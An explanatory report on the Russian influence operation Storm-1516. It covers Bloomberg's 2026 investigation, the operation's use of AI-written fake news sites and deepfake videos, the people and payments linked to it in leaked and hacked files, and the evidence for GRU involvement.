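# Storm-1516: the Russian disinformation network that uses AI fakes, and Bloomberg's 2026 investigation of it

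## What Storm-1516 is and what Bloomberg reported

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation, an organised effort to change what people believe or do by deceiving them. Since August 2023 its operators have invented scandals about Ukrainian and Western politicians and planted them online, typically through a video of a supposed witness and an article on a website made to look like a news outlet. They use artificial intelligence (AI) to write articles in bulk and, increasingly, to make or alter the videos. Western and Ukrainian officials link the operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

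An early story began on 30 September 2023, when a YouTube account with no earlier posts published a video of a woman who presented herself as a former intern at Cartier in New York. She claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million in the shop during the couple's visit to the United Nations and had then insisted that the shop fire the intern. The video showed a receipt just long enough for viewers to copy it. Within days news sites in Africa ran the story, Russian media cited the African sites, and users on X (formerly Twitter) then shared it in English well over 20,000 times. On 7 October the Italian news site Open showed that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.

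### Discovery and roots

That reconstruction comes from *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023). Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina, discovered the operation. They connected the Cartier hoax to a wider campaign through a website called DC Weekly, the only outlet with an apparent American audience that had carried the story. Among the site's featured articles from August to November 2023, they found at least eleven more stories that followed the same pattern. Each began with a first-person video on a newly active account, moved to African or Arabic news sites, appeared on DC Weekly and then spread on social media. Later accounts repeat August 2023 as the operation's start date, but that is the date of the earliest stories researchers have found, and the operation may be somewhat older.

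Linvill and Warren called the technique narrative laundering, which means passing a false story through a series of outlets until readers can no longer see where it started. The KGB did much the same in 1983, when it planted a letter in an Indian newspaper blaming the United States for AIDS and later cited that newspaper as its source. Digital tools made the method faster and cheaper. DC Weekly filled its pages with Fox News articles that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) had apparently reworded. "This seems to be beta testing for the future of disinformation," Linvill said in Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'*. The Cartier witness was a real person playing a part, but deepfakes, which are video or audio in which AI has made or altered a person's face or voice, matter more in the later stories.

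The woman lived in St Petersburg, which was also home to the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" whose employees posed as ordinary Americans online before the 2016 US presidential election. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, backed the agency, which was part of a wider programme called "Project Lakhta". By 2015 the agency had around 400 staff split across two twelve-hour shifts, with about 80 of them working on American politics, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026). The agency closed in 2023 after Prigozhin's failed mutiny. He died that August, the month the first Storm-1516 stories appeared.

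It is hard to establish how much of the old organisation survives in the new one. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, notes that Microsoft describes Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the agency. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), writing for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, say others have reported that it is an offshoot. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) says former troll-factory employees are believed to belong to the group. This looks more like one judgement being repeated than three separate findings, and Microsoft's "likely" tends to be dropped in the repetition.

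A more concrete link is the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a self-described human rights group that Prigozhin inaugurated. In *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience*, gnidaproject describes the foundation as formerly part of Lakhta and closely tied to Storm-1516. Linvill and Warren had already noticed that a portrait on one of DC Weekly's invented author pages also appeared on the foundation's website. By itself, the portrait is weak evidence of shared management, because the man pictured was a real pro-Russian journalist whom the foundation had interviewed, and his picture could have reached both sites in other ways.

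### Storm-1516, Neva Flood and CopyCop

The name comes from Microsoft, which names hostile groups after weather. "Storm" followed by a four-digit number is a temporary label for a cluster of activity that its analysts have not yet firmly attributed to anyone. Microsoft was using the name Storm-1516 publicly by April 2024, in *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024).

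Microsoft now lists the operation as Neva Flood. "Flood" marks an influence operation, and the first word distinguishes it from others, with Russian operations named after Russian rivers. Microsoft replaces a Storm label with a permanent name once its analysts reach high confidence about the actor's origin or identity. It gives Neva Flood's origin only as "Russia", so the new name does not attribute the operation to the GRU. Most journalists and researchers still use the old label, which also has its own row in Microsoft's list.

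Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, uses the name CopyCop, mainly in work on the operation's AI-written websites. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) gives Storm-1516 as another name for CopyCop, and Microsoft also equates the two. All three names therefore nominally refer to one operation, but its boundaries are less clear, because analysts recognise Storm-1516 by a pattern of behaviour and partly decide for themselves where that pattern stops. gnidaproject found that the X accounts that distribute Storm-1516 stories sometimes also push material associated with Rostec, Russia's state arms conglomerate, and with Rybar, a pro-war channel. The team could not tell whether one centre directs all of this or whether somebody who runs part of the distribution works for several clients.

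Doppelganger, which Microsoft first tracked as Storm-1099, is a separate operation from Storm-1516. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes how its staff publish fakes under the names of real news outlets. They are best known for cloning the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*. Storm-1679, now called Oka Flood, also impersonates media outlets, and other researchers track it as Matryoshka or Operation Overload, according to Gilbert in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Storm-1516 usually invents both the witness and the outlet, though Bloomberg also attributes to it a fake BBC report about a stolen Cézanne in the Ukrainian president's office.

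### Bloomberg's investigation of April 2026

Bloomberg published its investigation in late April 2026 and called Storm-1516 the Kremlin's "most powerful covert weapon" in the information war. Bloomberg released an explainer video, *What Is Storm-1516?* (2026), in early May, and then a podcast episode.

The reporters, Stephanie Baker and a data journalist, looked for stories that shared certain features. Baker described these features in the podcast episode *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (Holder and Baker, 2026), which has a written summary online. A typical story has a pro-Kremlin slant and relies on a "whistleblower" or a sham news site whose claims nobody can check. The documents are forged and often contain misspellings. The videos may have small faults, such as a head that does not move with the body or lips that slip out of sync with the voice. In one case with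 most of these features, a video claimed that Zelenska had bought a Bugatti for €4.5 million, with a misspelled invoice as proof. Bugatti denied the sale, but the video still went viral.

Linvill and Warren had also identified Storm-1516 stories by their resemblance to a template. This method can wrongly include imitators who copy the template and miss genuine Storm-1516 stories that depart from it. Faults in a video are the weakest sign of the network's work, since any careless forger leaves them, and Baker's reporting found that AI fakes had become much harder to spot within a year.

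Bloomberg used this method to identify more than 190 fabricated stories that had appeared since August 2023, according to a detailed summary by Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile. Each story is one false claim together with all the videos, articles and posts that carry it. The podcast summary's figure of "nearly 200 posts" is probably loose wording, because a single story can generate thousands of posts. More than 40 percent of the stories targeted Ukraine, and another third concerned elections in other countries.

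Storm-1516 first targeted Ukraine, then the 2024 US presidential election and, after Donald Trump's victory, European leaders. Huet and colleagues also saw this shift towards the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. They attribute it to the near disappearance of American financial support for Ukraine, which made France and Germany more important backers to discredit.

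Bloomberg also found that output was growing. In the first quarter of 2026 the operators produced stories at twice the rate of the same quarter a year earlier, and by late March and early April something new appeared almost every day. Elections explain some of the increase. Meduza mentions several dozen items about Hungary, which voted in April, and more than 25 about Armenia, which was to vote in June. But Germany voted in February 2025, during the quarter used for comparison, so elections are unlikely to account for the whole increase. An older count also suggests growth. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub had tracked at least 52 narratives up to 3 October 2024, a little under four a month. If Bloomberg's total is right, the rate since then has been more than seven a month. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted by their own criteria, and because the attention the operation now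 gets makes each new story easier to find.

Two other findings drew attention at the time. JD Vance, then a senator and now the US vice president, had repeated an invented claim that associates of the Ukrainian president bought two yachts for $75 million. Ukrainian intelligence also said that a GRU unit paid for the operation's servers and AI tools. Hock (2026) has since reported, in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, on hacked files that show a Moscow think tank financing John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who works for the operation.

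### What the different counts count

Several other totals circulate besides Bloomberg's, and some are similar enough to confuse. The Ukrainian Week credits one to Microsoft's threat analysts. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, which is under the country's National Security and Defense Council, relayed another from the deepfake-detection company Sensity AI, as the news agency Ukrinform reported in *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*. The center also keeps its own tally, which The Odessa Journal has published. NewsGuard's figure for 2025 comes from *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025).

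| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linvill and Warren | Storm-1516 stories on DC Weekly | August–November 2023 | at least 12 |
| Clemson's Media Forensics Hub | Storm-1516 narratives | August 2023–3 October 2024 | at least 52 |
| Bloomberg, via Meduza | Storm-1516 fabricated stories | August 2023–April 2026 | more than 190 |
| NewsGuard (Maitland and Lee) | Storm-1516 false claims about the war in Ukraine | 2025 | 24 |
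| DFRLab | Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia | from spring 2025 | 45 |
| Microsoft, via The Ukrainian Week | AI-generated videos for Storm-1516 | January–March 2026 | more than 1,000 |
| Sensity AI, via Ukrinform | Synthetic videos in a Russian campaign, with no mention of Storm-1516 | not given | more than 1,000 |
| Center for Countering Disinformation, via The Odessa Journal | Russian information operations of every kind | from January 2025 | 191 |

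Microsoft's figure of a thousand videos in three months and Bloomberg's figure of 190 stories in almost three years can both be right only if most stories come in many versions. Even if half of Bloomberg's stories dated from that one quarter, there would have to be more than ten videos per story on average. Different languages, re-edits and fresh uploads could produce that many, if Microsoft was counting individual clips.

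The Microsoft figure of a thousand videos is somewhat uncertain, however. The Ukrainian Week reports that 40 percent of the narratives in Microsoft's videos concerned Ukraine and one third concerned elections, whereas Meduza gives the same shares for all of Storm-1516's fabricated stories. Two separate datasets would be unlikely to split the same way. Meduza's version is more likely to be right, because it follows Bloomberg's findings point by point and does not mention the thousand videos. The shares therefore probably describe the 190 stories, and the thousand videos are best treated as a second-hand indication of volume.

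Sensity AI's figure of a thousand refers to something different, a modular set of videos for different audiences that its researchers described as a "narrative kill chain". The videos for Ukrainian soldiers present resistance as futile and the front as collapsing, those for civilians aim to create exhaustion and distrust of institutions, and others are for Western viewers. Only the Western material resembles what Storm-1516 does, since neither Clemson nor Bloomberg described efforts to demoralise soldiers. Some of the material may overlap, but it would be a mistake to add the two figures together or use one to confirm the other.

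The near-match between 190 and 191 is a coincidence. The Ukrainian center's tally starts in 2025, more than a year after Bloomberg's, and covers Russian operations generally, with Storm-1516 as one of several methods. The center also reports a total of at least 84.5 million views. Platforms count a view each time they display a post, so the total doesn't measure how many people saw the posts or believed them. Meduza's account of the investigation doesn't mention the center. The Ukrainian evidence in that account comes from the intelligence service and concerns who pays and who coordinates.

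NewsGuard counted only 24 claims because Maitland and Lee used a database of false claims about the war, which leaves out most of the election stories. The count is useful for comparison with RT and Sputnik, the Russian state's main foreign-language media, which accounted for 15 claims that year under the same rule. DFRLab counted 45 campaigns against Armenia, compared with Bloomberg's 25 or so items, at least partly because DFRLab published in late July, after the Armenian election, while Bloomberg had stopped counting in April.

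The origin of the figure "more than 1,500 fabricated videos and websites" is unclear. Neither Meduza's nor The Ukrainian Week's summary of the investigation includes it. The figure also mixes two units, since one website can hold thousands of articles and one video may be a copy of another. It cannot be compared with the totals above without a source that states who counted and over what period.

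## The people and organisations behind the network

Storm-1516 has links to at least two parts of the Russian state. Sofiya Zakharova, an official in Vladimir Putin's Presidential Administration, handled reports on the operation's stories. A man at the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, paid John Mark Dougan, who ran the operation's early websites. The *Washington Post* identified the man as a GRU officer. It is still unclear how the Presidential Administration and the GRU are connected in this work, or which of them directs the operation.

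Most of what outsiders know about these people comes from documents never meant for publication. A European intelligence service obtained the papers behind the *Post*'s October 2024 article on Dougan. Files from the Social Design Agency, a contractor that makes propaganda for the Presidential Administration, leaked in 2026. On 10 November 2026, hackers published material from Dougan's computers online.

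### The Presidential Administration

The highest-ranking official in these accounts is Sergei Kiriyenko. Lyndell reported in The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, that in 2022 the Presidential Administration under Kiriyenko and a public relations specialist, Ilya Gambashidze, set up a team for "natively promoting Russian narratives in unfriendly countries". Gambashidze's Social Design Agency became a hub for the work. The administration oversees hundreds of people doing it, including Foreign Ministry staff who write stories in several languages and pass them off as Western journalism. This apparatus is behind Doppelganger, and Kiriyenko's position at the top of it does not by itself connect him to Storm-1516.

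The connection is Zakharova, who works in the administration's directorate for information and communication technology. gnidaproject concludes in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* that she coordinates all of the administration's "disinformation for export". The leaked files include proposals for influence operations against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries, along with screenshots from a workplace chat server. The screenshots were very likely taken from an account named "Kristin Killer", which the server's user directory lists as Zakharova's.

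After hackers broke into the Social Design Agency in 2024, Zakharova questioned the contractors in a way that customers don't usually question suppliers, which suggests how much authority she had over them. She asked Gambashidze and Nikolay Tupikin, who heads an affiliated company called Struktura, why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings, how intruders had got into Tupikin's network so easily, and whether either man worked for a foreign intelligence service.

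Storm-1516 comes up in Zakharova's conversation with somebody code-named "Edward Bernays", after the Austrian-American pioneer of public relations. She sent this person a report on "successes in Armenia", about the false story that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan had a mansion in Marseille, and another on the supposed corruption of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. gnidaproject had already attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516 and is certain that the Storm-1516 team wrote the reports. The reports mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread the stories and whose posts alone brought in millions of views. They also track debunkings and how widely those spread, presumably because a rebuttal shows that somebody noticed the story.

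The gnidaproject team infers from this that the operation at least coordinates with Zakharova. That seems right if the team has correctly identified who wrote the reports. But she could have a report on a campaign without having ordered it, because another agency could have sent it to her for information or to claim credit.

A campaign against Norway looks more like the result of an order. "Edward Bernays" sent out a specification for disrupting the Internet Governance Forum, an international meeting held in Lillestrøm, near Oslo, in June 2025. Russia had wanted to host it but lost to Norway. The stated goal was to "provoke a political scandal" and damage Norway's reputation as organiser. One suggested story was that developing countries would have no representatives there because of "risks of illegal migration". Storm-1516 attacked the forum that June, which fits the specification's target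 and timing, but its story, about an environmental disaster in a nearby river, does not match. Perhaps the operators worked from a later version or were free to choose their own false story.

It is unclear who "Edward Bernays" is. Most of the available messages in the conversation are about sabotage designed to make headlines. One report describes how operatives left pigs' heads bearing Emmanuel Macron's name beside mosques and Islamic centres in Paris in September 2025. In another message, the contact shared a news article and added, "They're writing about us". The article covered arrests in Germany, where police suspected several people of blocking the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars and leaving stickers that would put the blame on the Greens.

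The Dossier Center, another Russian investigative outlet, has linked GRU officers to similar operations. gnidaproject therefore thinks it highly likely that "Bernays" has a connection to the GRU. This is an inference from similar methods, and nobody has identified the person behind the account. If the inference is correct, the GRU was clearing such operations with Zakharova, and this conversation is one link between the two lines of authority over Storm-1516. Even then, gnidaproject considers the GRU's exact role unclear.

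Sources also disagree about which team made one of the most successful stories attributed to Storm-1516, the invented yacht purchase that JD Vance repeated. Staff at the Social Design Agency kept reposts of the story and attempts to debunk it in a folder titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group", which they intended for the Presidential Administration. Lyndell therefore credits the story to Doppelganger. But Bloomberg counts it as Storm-1516's, and the English version appeared on DC Weekly, the website that first led researchers to Storm-1516.

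The folder also held reports on the Stars of David that appeared on Paris buildings in autumn 2023. Lyndell writes that Russian agents painted the stars, while the Social Design Agency's team used its bots to spread photographs of them. So the agency's staff evidently included operations they had only amplified, and they had an obvious reason to show their client as many successes as possible. The simplest explanation for the yacht story is that they were taking credit for someone else's work there too, though the two operations may share more work than their separate names suggest.

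### The Center for Geopolitical Expertise and Yuri Khoroshenky

Valery Korovin runs the Center for Geopolitical Expertise from 11 Bryusov Lane in Moscow, where his team meets every few weeks, according to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), the main article by the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV on the Dougan hack. The ultranationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin, who co-founded the center, leads his Eurasian Movement from the same headquarters and wants Russia to dominate the continent "from Vladivostok to Lisbon". His daughter Darya worked at the center until a car bomb, probably Ukrainian, killed her in 2022.

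Bernhard holds the center responsible for Storm-1516, while gnidaproject describes Dougan as one of the "key contractors" of a Storm-1516 group. That wording leaves room for other contractors and for management somewhere else. A think tank that meets every few weeks could plausibly plan a campaign and pay for websites, but it is less clear that it could produce a new fake almost every day, as Storm-1516 was doing by April 2026.

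The center's link to the GRU is Yuri Khoroshenky, whose name also appears as Khoroshevsky. He was the center's deputy director, a post that *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes as a cover for his work in Unit 29155, the GRU unit for sabotage and political influence abroad. According to gnidaproject, he had worked with the center since at least 2021.

Dougan's hacked messages give an example of how Khoroshenky used him. On the evening of 19 May 2022, Khoroshenky sent him two links, one to the channel of Tim Kirby, a host on Russian television, and one to a channel with fewer than a thousand subscribers. He asked Dougan to post both on Telegram, and Dougan did so at once. The links promoted the debunked claim that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia were doing something sinister. Lyndell writes that Unit 29155 had been promoting that claim since 2018, and the Russian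 original of the article, *Неуловимый Джо* (Линделл, 2026), credits the unit with inventing it. The exchange took place more than a year before the first known Storm-1516 story, when Khoroshenky was asking Dougan to pass on other people's material rather than make his own.

The *Washington Post* had identified Khoroshenky in 2024 from the European intelligence service's documents. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the opening of the *Post* article, in which Catherine Belton reports that a GRU officer funded Dougan. Some of the payments came after his fake news sites had run into access problems, according to Belton. She also reports that Dougan was working directly with military intelligence on deepfakes against Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

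Dougan denied nearly all of it at the time. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2024), an unofficial copy of The Verge's coverage, he told the *Post* that he was not behind DC Weekly and the other sites, that he did not know Korovin or Khoroshenky, and that he worked as an IT consultant for an American company. The hacked files contain his conversations with Korovin and Khoroshenky.

However, those files do not establish who employed Khoroshenky. Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a German fact-checking site's review of the CORRECTIV article, notes that the leak itself does not show that he belonged to Unit 29155. CORRECTIV takes that claim from the *Post*, which took it from documents that an intelligence service chose to share. The US Treasury has also reported that a GRU unit funded and guided the center. The hack is therefore strong evidence that Khoroshenky paid Dougan, but it adds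 much less to the evidence that the money came from the GRU.

### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

The role of Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice is less clear. It publishes Storm-1516 stories and may produce some of them. But the payments CORRECTIV found went from Korovin's center to Dougan, and Dugin's circle is a different group from Prigozhin's troll factory. The foundation could be one of the "counterparties" in the reports Zakharova shared, though this is a guess.

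If the foundation does supply stories, Storm-1516 is probably several organisations working together, all of which existed before August 2023. That would fit the variety of outlets and paymasters in the documents. It would also mean that the phrase "the Storm-1516 team", which researchers use for convenience, is somewhat misleading.

### John Mark Dougan and the hacked files

Dougan is a former US Marine and a former deputy sheriff in Palm Beach County, Florida. He moved to Russia in 2016, by Lyndell's account to avoid prison, and supported himself as an IT consultant. He began working for the center in 2021, when Korovin's team was planning a new foundation and wanted him to look after its website and video streams. He was not well off. In July 2022 he needed 165,000 rubles in a bank account to qualify for a Russian residence permit, and a friend he called "oligarch Igor" lent him 70,000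 of them.

CORRECTIV and The Insider saw Dougan's files before the hackers published them, and ran their articles on 10 and 11 November 2026. The hackers are a pro-Ukrainian group that calls itself BORSCHT, according to Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises Justin Ling's *Toronto Star* column about the hack. The material is presented as a reconstructed computer desktop containing chats from several messaging services, emails, documents, photographs, browser data and a simulation of the program Dougan used to mass-produce articles.

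A person who wanted to stay anonymous gave CORRECTIV's journalists access to the data and told them it was incomplete. The journalists checked samples and compared them with other data where they could. One person whose email appears in the files confirmed sending it to Dougan. As another check, Ling found his own conversations with Dougan in the files, hundreds of messages going back more than three years.

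These checks make it very unlikely that the archive as a whole is a forgery. They are less likely to catch a single false document among thousands of real ones, and they cannot show what the hackers left out or failed to get. Faktenfackel reasonably describes the material as a solid lead that would not amount to proof in court. The two newsrooms also worked from the same data, so their agreement about what it contains is not independent confirmation.

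#### The payments

The payment records matter most for establishing who stood behind Dougan. On 24 August 2022 Khoroshenky announced a transfer, and soon afterwards sent a receipt for 108,000 rubles, then less than €2,000, "for August and the equipment". The wording suggests something like a monthly wage plus expenses. Hock reports that Khoroshenky regularly sent such proof of payment in 2022 and 2023 for the running of Dougan's fake websites. The center was therefore paying Dougan a year before the first known Storm-1516 story, so the operation probably grew out of an existing working relationship.

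When CORRECTIV asked Dougan about the payments, he changed his account from 2024 and said he worked for the center as an "adviser". He denied receiving money for running DC Weekly or ever accepting money from anybody named Yuri, but added that he would gladly take some if the GRU offered it. Faktenfackel points out that this denial does not rule out payments from the center or through another sender, and leaves the receipts unexplained.

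#### The program for articles

Dougan's program used AI to fill more than 40 websites with thousands of articles. Most of the sites that CORRECTIV describes posed as local American media, but some were in French, Ukrainian and Swahili. According to Raw Story, Ling puts the output at more than 20,000 articles on 45 sites. In his stored instructions, Dougan told the AI models to rewrite news with a pro-Russian slant, in one case as a "pro-Russian journalist".

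A slide from Dougan's November 2024 presentation gives a much higher figure of 181 websites launched that May. The program may list only the sites still in use when the hackers copied it. But the slide is a poor source for how much Dougan had done, because his living depended on impressing the people who paid him.

#### The FSB contacts

The files show that Dougan was also in touch with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which complicates the view that he worked for the GRU. In November 2024, a contact saved as "Vlad FSB" wrote to him on Signal about proposing work on other countries, and named Germany, France, Poland and Britain. The contact added that Germany would soon hold an election and that it was possible to "help pro-Russian forces" there. The Insider identified the contact as an FSB officer named Vladislav Yevsyukov.

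Dougan's relationship with the FSB lasted until at least June 2026, when, Ling reports, he recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his FSB handler. He also boasted to an FSB handler about a release on the supposed biolabs by Tulsi Gabbard, who became US director of national intelligence in 2025. The boast suggests that he was still trying to prove his worth to the security services four years after Khoroshenky had asked him to post about the same laboratories. It is not evidence that he played any part in Gabbard's decision.

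Dougan has long denied any ties to the Russian government. The contacts with the FSB make that denial very hard to believe, even if Khoroshenky did not belong to the GRU.

#### The quarrels

His employers do not seem to have valued him highly. In 2025 he complained about a budget of around $3,000 a month. Lyndell concludes that he did all his work for the Kremlin for "virtually no money" and describes him as a largely forgotten former star of Russian television, pressing his services on officials who had tired of him. He may have exaggerated his poverty because he was asking for more money, but the few sums in the published accounts are small.

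The *Post*'s investigation pleased him. He wrote about the article, "God damn, but I love that photo. Lol", and sent it to his friends and to people he barely knew. He also suspected that a close friend, the former British soldier Mike Jones, had leaked the information behind it, and he considered suing Jones.

By March 2026 Dougan was furious about censorship. Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, had begun to block Telegram and had tightened restrictions on VPNs, which people use to get around such blocks. Dougan told his Moscow friends that he was nearly ready to call on citizens to rise up, and that he would start a campaign against the "Nazis" who ran the regulator. Korovin tried to calm him down, writing that it had not been worth moving to Russia "just to end up in prison" when that could have happened in America. Dougan also threatened to leave for Belarus. These messages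 were bad for him and of no use to his paymasters, so it is unlikely that anybody staged them.

### Who makes the videos, and how much Dougan still matters

The people who film, edit and voice most of the videos remain unidentified. Dougan helped make at least one, since gnidaproject recognised his voice in a campaign's narration. It thinks he is probably still involved in producing content. The Social Design Agency has designers who make deepfakes, but their known work is for Doppelganger. The woman in the Cartier video lived in St Petersburg, so somebody was recruiting performers there in 2023. The former troll-factory staff are natural suspects, but nobody has published messages or payment records that would confirm their involvement.

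Dougan's part in the websites is better documented, and it seems to have shrunk. gnidaproject regards him as a key contractor from late 2023 to late 2024, when he operated the fake news sites, but found no clear evidence that he was running them from 2025 onwards. At about that time, the operators mostly stopped relying on a standing network and began to set up a throwaway site for each story. They built larger networks only for big campaigns, such as the German election of February 2025 (about 100 sites) and the Moldovan parliamentary election later that year (at least 175).

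Dougan's role is hardest to establish in the German campaign. He received the message from "Vlad FSB" about Germany three months before the vote, and CORRECTIV believes the campaign bears his signature. The German government attributed it to Korovin's center. However, CORRECTIV found no concrete trace of the campaign in Dougan's files, his program's list of sites includes none in German, and he denies any connection to election interference. The archive is incomplete, so the lack of traces does not rule out his involvement, but somebody else at the center could also have copied his method, which had been in use for more than a year by then.

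Dougan's reputation as the "architect" of Storm-1516, as Hock calls him, may well be fair for the websites of 2023 and 2024, but it fits the operation in 2026 poorly. Output grew sharply early that year, when Dougan was raging about blocked internet access and had lost much of his standing in Moscow, so whoever was behind the increase evidently did not depend much on him. He is now the best-documented member of the network largely because hackers got into his computers, and no comparable archive from Korovin or Khoroshenky has come out.

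## The evidence that Russian military intelligence controls it

There is strong public evidence that the GRU paid for part of Storm-1516 and that one of its officers guided that part, but much weaker evidence that the GRU commands the whole operation. News reports often blur this difference because "linked to", "backed by" and "run by" the GRU sound similar but mean different things.

### How investigators attribute an operation

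An attribution is a reasoned public finding about who is behind an operation. Investigators usually start with websites or accounts that seem to belong together, then try to link them to a person, an organisation and finally a government. The public tends to see less of the evidence at each step.

People who set up dozens of websites reuse servers, settings and habits, leaving technical traces that investigators can start from. VIGINUM, the French government agency that detects foreign digital interference, had used these traces to tie at least 293 past and present websites to the CopyCop network by late March 2025. They led to Dougan because the network had grown around websites he openly claimed as his own, including one where he sold computer equipment. Such traces can show who runs a website, but they rarely show who paid for it. They also became scarcer from January 2024, as the operators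 hid more of their sites behind Cloudflare, which conceals where a website is hosted, and stopped making mistakes that researchers had publicly described.

Storm-1516's similarity to Lakhta, the Prigozhin programme behind the troll factory, is weaker evidence. VIGINUM counted at least 17 media outlets that carried Storm-1516 stories and had earlier carried material for Lakhta. It suspects that former Lakhta staff brought their contacts with them, but someone else could have read about the method and copied it.

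Payments are better evidence of a working relationship, though a receipt does not always show what the money was for. Lyndell writes that Dougan also became "a miniature cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU", so a transfer between him and a GRU officer may not have been payment for fake news. The receipt marked "for August and the equipment" is more informative than one showing only an amount.

Human sources, meaning people inside or close to an organisation who talk to an intelligence service, can explain who gives the orders and why. They can also lie, exaggerate or repeat gossip, and outsiders almost never get to question them. Intercepted or stolen messages can be the best evidence, since a written order shows who gave it and who received it. But the people in the Social Design Agency chats used code names, and whoever releases messages decides what to leave out.

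Governments combine these kinds of evidence and usually publish only the conclusion. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal.

### The American findings of 2024

Before the US presidential election of November 2024, American intelligence agencies blamed Russia for several fake videos. On 25 October the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly assessed that "Russian actors" had made a video of somebody tearing up ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. They based this partly on what Russian influence actors had done before, and did not name a particular Russian agency. VIGINUM later counted at least twelve Storm-1516 operations against that election and noted that the American authorities had attributed some of them to the Russian government.

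On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its director, Korovin. *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* contains the most detailed government account of the GRU's role. According to the Treasury, the center's staff used AI tools to create disinformation "at the direction of, and with financial support from, the GRU". The GRU's money helped them build and maintain a server for the AI tools, rent the apartment that housed it, and keep at least 100 websites running. They built their own server to avoid foreign hosting companies, which would have blocked them. A GRU officer affiliated with the center had directed Korovin and his staff in operations against the election since at least 2024.

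The Treasury did not give the GRU unit's number, but described it as overseeing sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare against the West, which fits Unit 29155. The Insider holds Unit 29155 responsible for poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent. The unit also has a cyber wing of mostly young recruits under experienced handlers, which the UK government's *Profile GRU cyber and hybrid threat operations* calls "ill-disciplined and haphazard".

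The Treasury did not name Storm-1516 or Dougan either. The match depends on the center, the websites and a manipulated video about a vice-presidential candidate. VIGINUM attributes to Storm-1516 a video that falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate, of sexual assault. The Treasury also referred to "U.S.-based facilitators" who received GRU money. gnidaproject says this almost certainly means Dougan, but he had been living in Russia for eight years, so the Treasury either used the phrase loosely or meant other people.

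#### The legal grounds

The legal text supports a weaker claim than the headline. The Treasury sanctioned both Korovin and the center under Executive Order 13848, the American order on election interference, for having "engaged in, sponsored, concealed, or otherwise been complicit in" foreign malign influence. It also sanctioned the center under Executive Orders 13694 and 14024 and section 224 of CAATSA, a 2017 sanctions law, for being "owned or controlled by" the GRU or for having acted "for or on behalf of" it, directly or indirectly. An independent contractor that did a job for the GRU would also meet that test, so the designation is not a finding that the GRU owns or controls the center.

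Korovin's link to the GRU is even more indirect. The Treasury sanctioned him under Executive Order 14024 as a leader of the center, and the notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, links him to the center.

The Treasury published no evidence, did not say how confident it was, and did not have to prove its case in court before acting. Still, a detail as small as help with the rent suggests that American officials had seen bills or messages, or had a source close to the people who paid.

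### VIGINUM's report of May 2025

VIGINUM analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations up to 5 March 2025. It confirmed that Storm-1516 used the CopyCop sites almost every time, and judged that Dougan registered and maintained them. It also found close ties between Dougan, Korovin and Khoroshenky. But it could not confirm allegations that the center, Khoroshenky or Unit 29155 took a direct part in the operation, and it described Storm-1516 only as "potentially" coordinated by a Russian intelligence service.

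VIGINUM's most useful addition is evidence about Khoroshenky's identity. Its investigators found a "Yuri Timofeyevich Khoroshyovsky" listed as deputy director of the center in the programme of an October 2022 conference at Moscow State Linguistic University. Dougan and Korovin attended the same conference. The investigators then searched leaked Russian databases for the same first name and patronymic with the surname Khoroshenky, which the *Washington Post* had published. They found a Yuri Timofeyevich Khoroshenky, born on 30 November 1978, who had given his address as 76B Khoroshyovskoye Highway, the GRU's headquarters.

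VIGINUM could not establish that he had given the address by mistake, though journalists have used the same address to identify other GRU officers, including members of Unit 29155. A coincidence seems unlikely, because the patronymic from the conference programme and the surname from the *Post* together led to a man registered at the GRU's headquarters, and his apparent cover name is nearly the name of the road. This is good evidence that he worked for the GRU, but much weaker evidence of which unit he belonged to, and it does not show what he did for Storm-1516.

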